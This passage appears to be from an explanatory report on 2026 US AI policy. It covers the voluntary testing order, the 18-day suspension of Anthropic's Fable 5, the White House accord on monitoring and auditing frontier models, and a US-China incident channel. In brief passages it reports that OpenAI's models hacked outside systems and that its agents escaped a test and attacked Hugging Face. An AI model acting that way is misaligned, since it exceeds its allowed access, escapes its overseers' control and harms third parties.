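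Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary tests of frontier models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". David Sacks had secured that limit because he thought licensing would favour the biggest companies. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, argued that the country now had an "informal" licensing system anyway, without consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). An official told Axios that the controls were effective in "ensuring Anthropic worked with the administration" (Axios' *Three big AI trends collide*).

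### Did Anthropic's rivals gain?

OpenAI could have gained the most from the 18-day ban on Anthropic's models. It was about three weeks behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's August scores, so 18 days was most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI but only about 13 percent of its lead over Moonshot. But OpenAI also lost 13 days, and neither company had to stop training models. Anthropic beat its own record on the Intelligence Index in July and was still first on the Epoch index in August.

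The shutdown may even have hindered a Chinese rival, Moonshot. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, which came out 37 days after Fable 5. Fable 5 was available for only about 18 of those days, so if Moonshot did distill it, the shutdown roughly halved the time available.

Customers' trust could suffer lasting damage. Spencer Fane expects customers to start requiring AI suppliers to show that they can switch to another model, which would help smaller developers. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. Downloaded models don't carry that risk, and the best ones are Chinese. If winning means most of the world uses American AI, an order that cuts off every foreign customer could do more harm than a safety test would.

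### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters asked Trump at his golf resort in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) also quotes him accepting that "we can put guardrails" but blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen".

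House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" too, as long as the country kept its edge over China. Two days later, he ruled out a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves. According to Qi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. The leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action" to slow development. Neither he nor Johnson proposed a specific measure.

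In September, the leaders of several AI companies wanted limits, and officials cited China in refusing. People who accuse AI companies of using China to escape limits usually imagine the reverse, with officials wanting rules and companies resisting them. The accusation still fits earlier cases, in which OpenAI and Nvidia used the China argument against state laws. But the argument no longer depends on AI companies to make it, since officials kept using it after some of the companies had changed their minds.

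Not all the companies had changed sides, either. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the case for slowing down two days before Amodei's essay. Amodei accepts part of the China argument, and told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down.

Trump gave the China argument as his reason for refusing a slowdown, but there is no sign that he had been ready to adopt a limit before hearing it. He also thought the dangers were exaggerated, which could explain his refusal even if China had no AI industry. The argument may therefore have accompanied the refusal without causing it. The June restrictions also weaken the claim that the country couldn't accept any delay, since the government kept the best American model off the market for 18 days when it saw a security risk. An official could reply that Anthropic was free to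 keep training during that time, so the country's underlying lead was safe. That is a good argument against slowing training, but not against holding back a finished model until it is safe.

Sacks suggested that the companies simply "agree not to build" superintelligence, though antitrust law may forbid exactly that kind of agreement.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

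1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

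A company could follow all four steps of the accord and still train its next model as quickly as it can. The duty to fix problems might delay some releases, but the company decides what counts as fixed, and the auditor can't stop a launch. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, and competitors who can't see the results have little reason to trust one another more. The evaluators in Amodei's plan, by contrast, may publish what they find.

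The four layers could still have some value. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if a board committee heard them directly.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks already treated it as a success. On the same day, Trump asked Congress to pass a law making "super intelligence" the official term for AI. In November, Amodei proposed making audits compulsory, but Congress had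 not passed such a law by early December.

### Did any measure treat American developers alike?

A limit can ease the race among US AI companies only if it applies to every serious competitor, and none of the government's measures in 2026 did.

| Measure | Developers covered | Compulsory? | What it could delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order of June 2 | Those that choose to take part | No | Releases, if companies wait for up to 30 days of government tests |
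| Export controls of June 12 | Anthropic | Yes | Access to two finished models |
| Request to OpenAI in late June | OpenAI | Not formally | The general release of GPT-5.6 |
| Accord of September 29 | Six signatories | No | Nothing directly |

The June 2 order came closest to a common rule. If every developer waited 30 days for government tests, they would all keep their places. But waiting was voluntary, and a company that skipped the tests could gain up to a month on one that waited. A voluntary delay is hardest to keep when competitors are close, and Anthropic and OpenAI were only about three weeks apart.

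The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI were more alike than they look. Officials worried about the same level of hacking ability in both companies' models, and both models were open to the public by mid-July. The government says it first asked Anthropic to pause, so it may have treated Anthropic more harshly because the company refused. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and Lutnick addressed his final letter to another executive instead of Amodei. Without published criteria, it's impossible to tell how much politics mattered, or whether Google and SpaceX would get the same treatment for a similar model.

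Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. So the government could have applied the June standard fairly only by stopping nearly all new deployments, which it would never have accepted. Anthropic wanted a law that let the government block unsafe releases through a clear process based on technical evidence. Such a law could set a standard that companies can meet and apply it to all of them.

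### The hotline with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On September 25, the White House published a fact sheet on the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both its passage on AI and a nearly identical Chinese text. They contain two commitments:

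- The countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November.
- They agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

Neither passage defines an incident or requires a government to report one. Neither limits what Chinese or American companies may build.

A hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These measures make the race less likely to end in conflict, but they don't slow it.

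According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. On November 11, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported Bessent's announcement that the US-China AI dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). By early December, the two governments had announced no limit on AI development.

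Both governments had also been considering ways to keep their best models from each other. Axios reported in July that American officials were discussing how to restrict Chinese access to American models, and cited a Reuters report that Chinese officials had met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to Chinese ones. Some of Trump's officials were also considering a new body to vet powerful models, possibly with other countries. Such a body would come closer to a shared limit than a hotline does, but steps like this can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.
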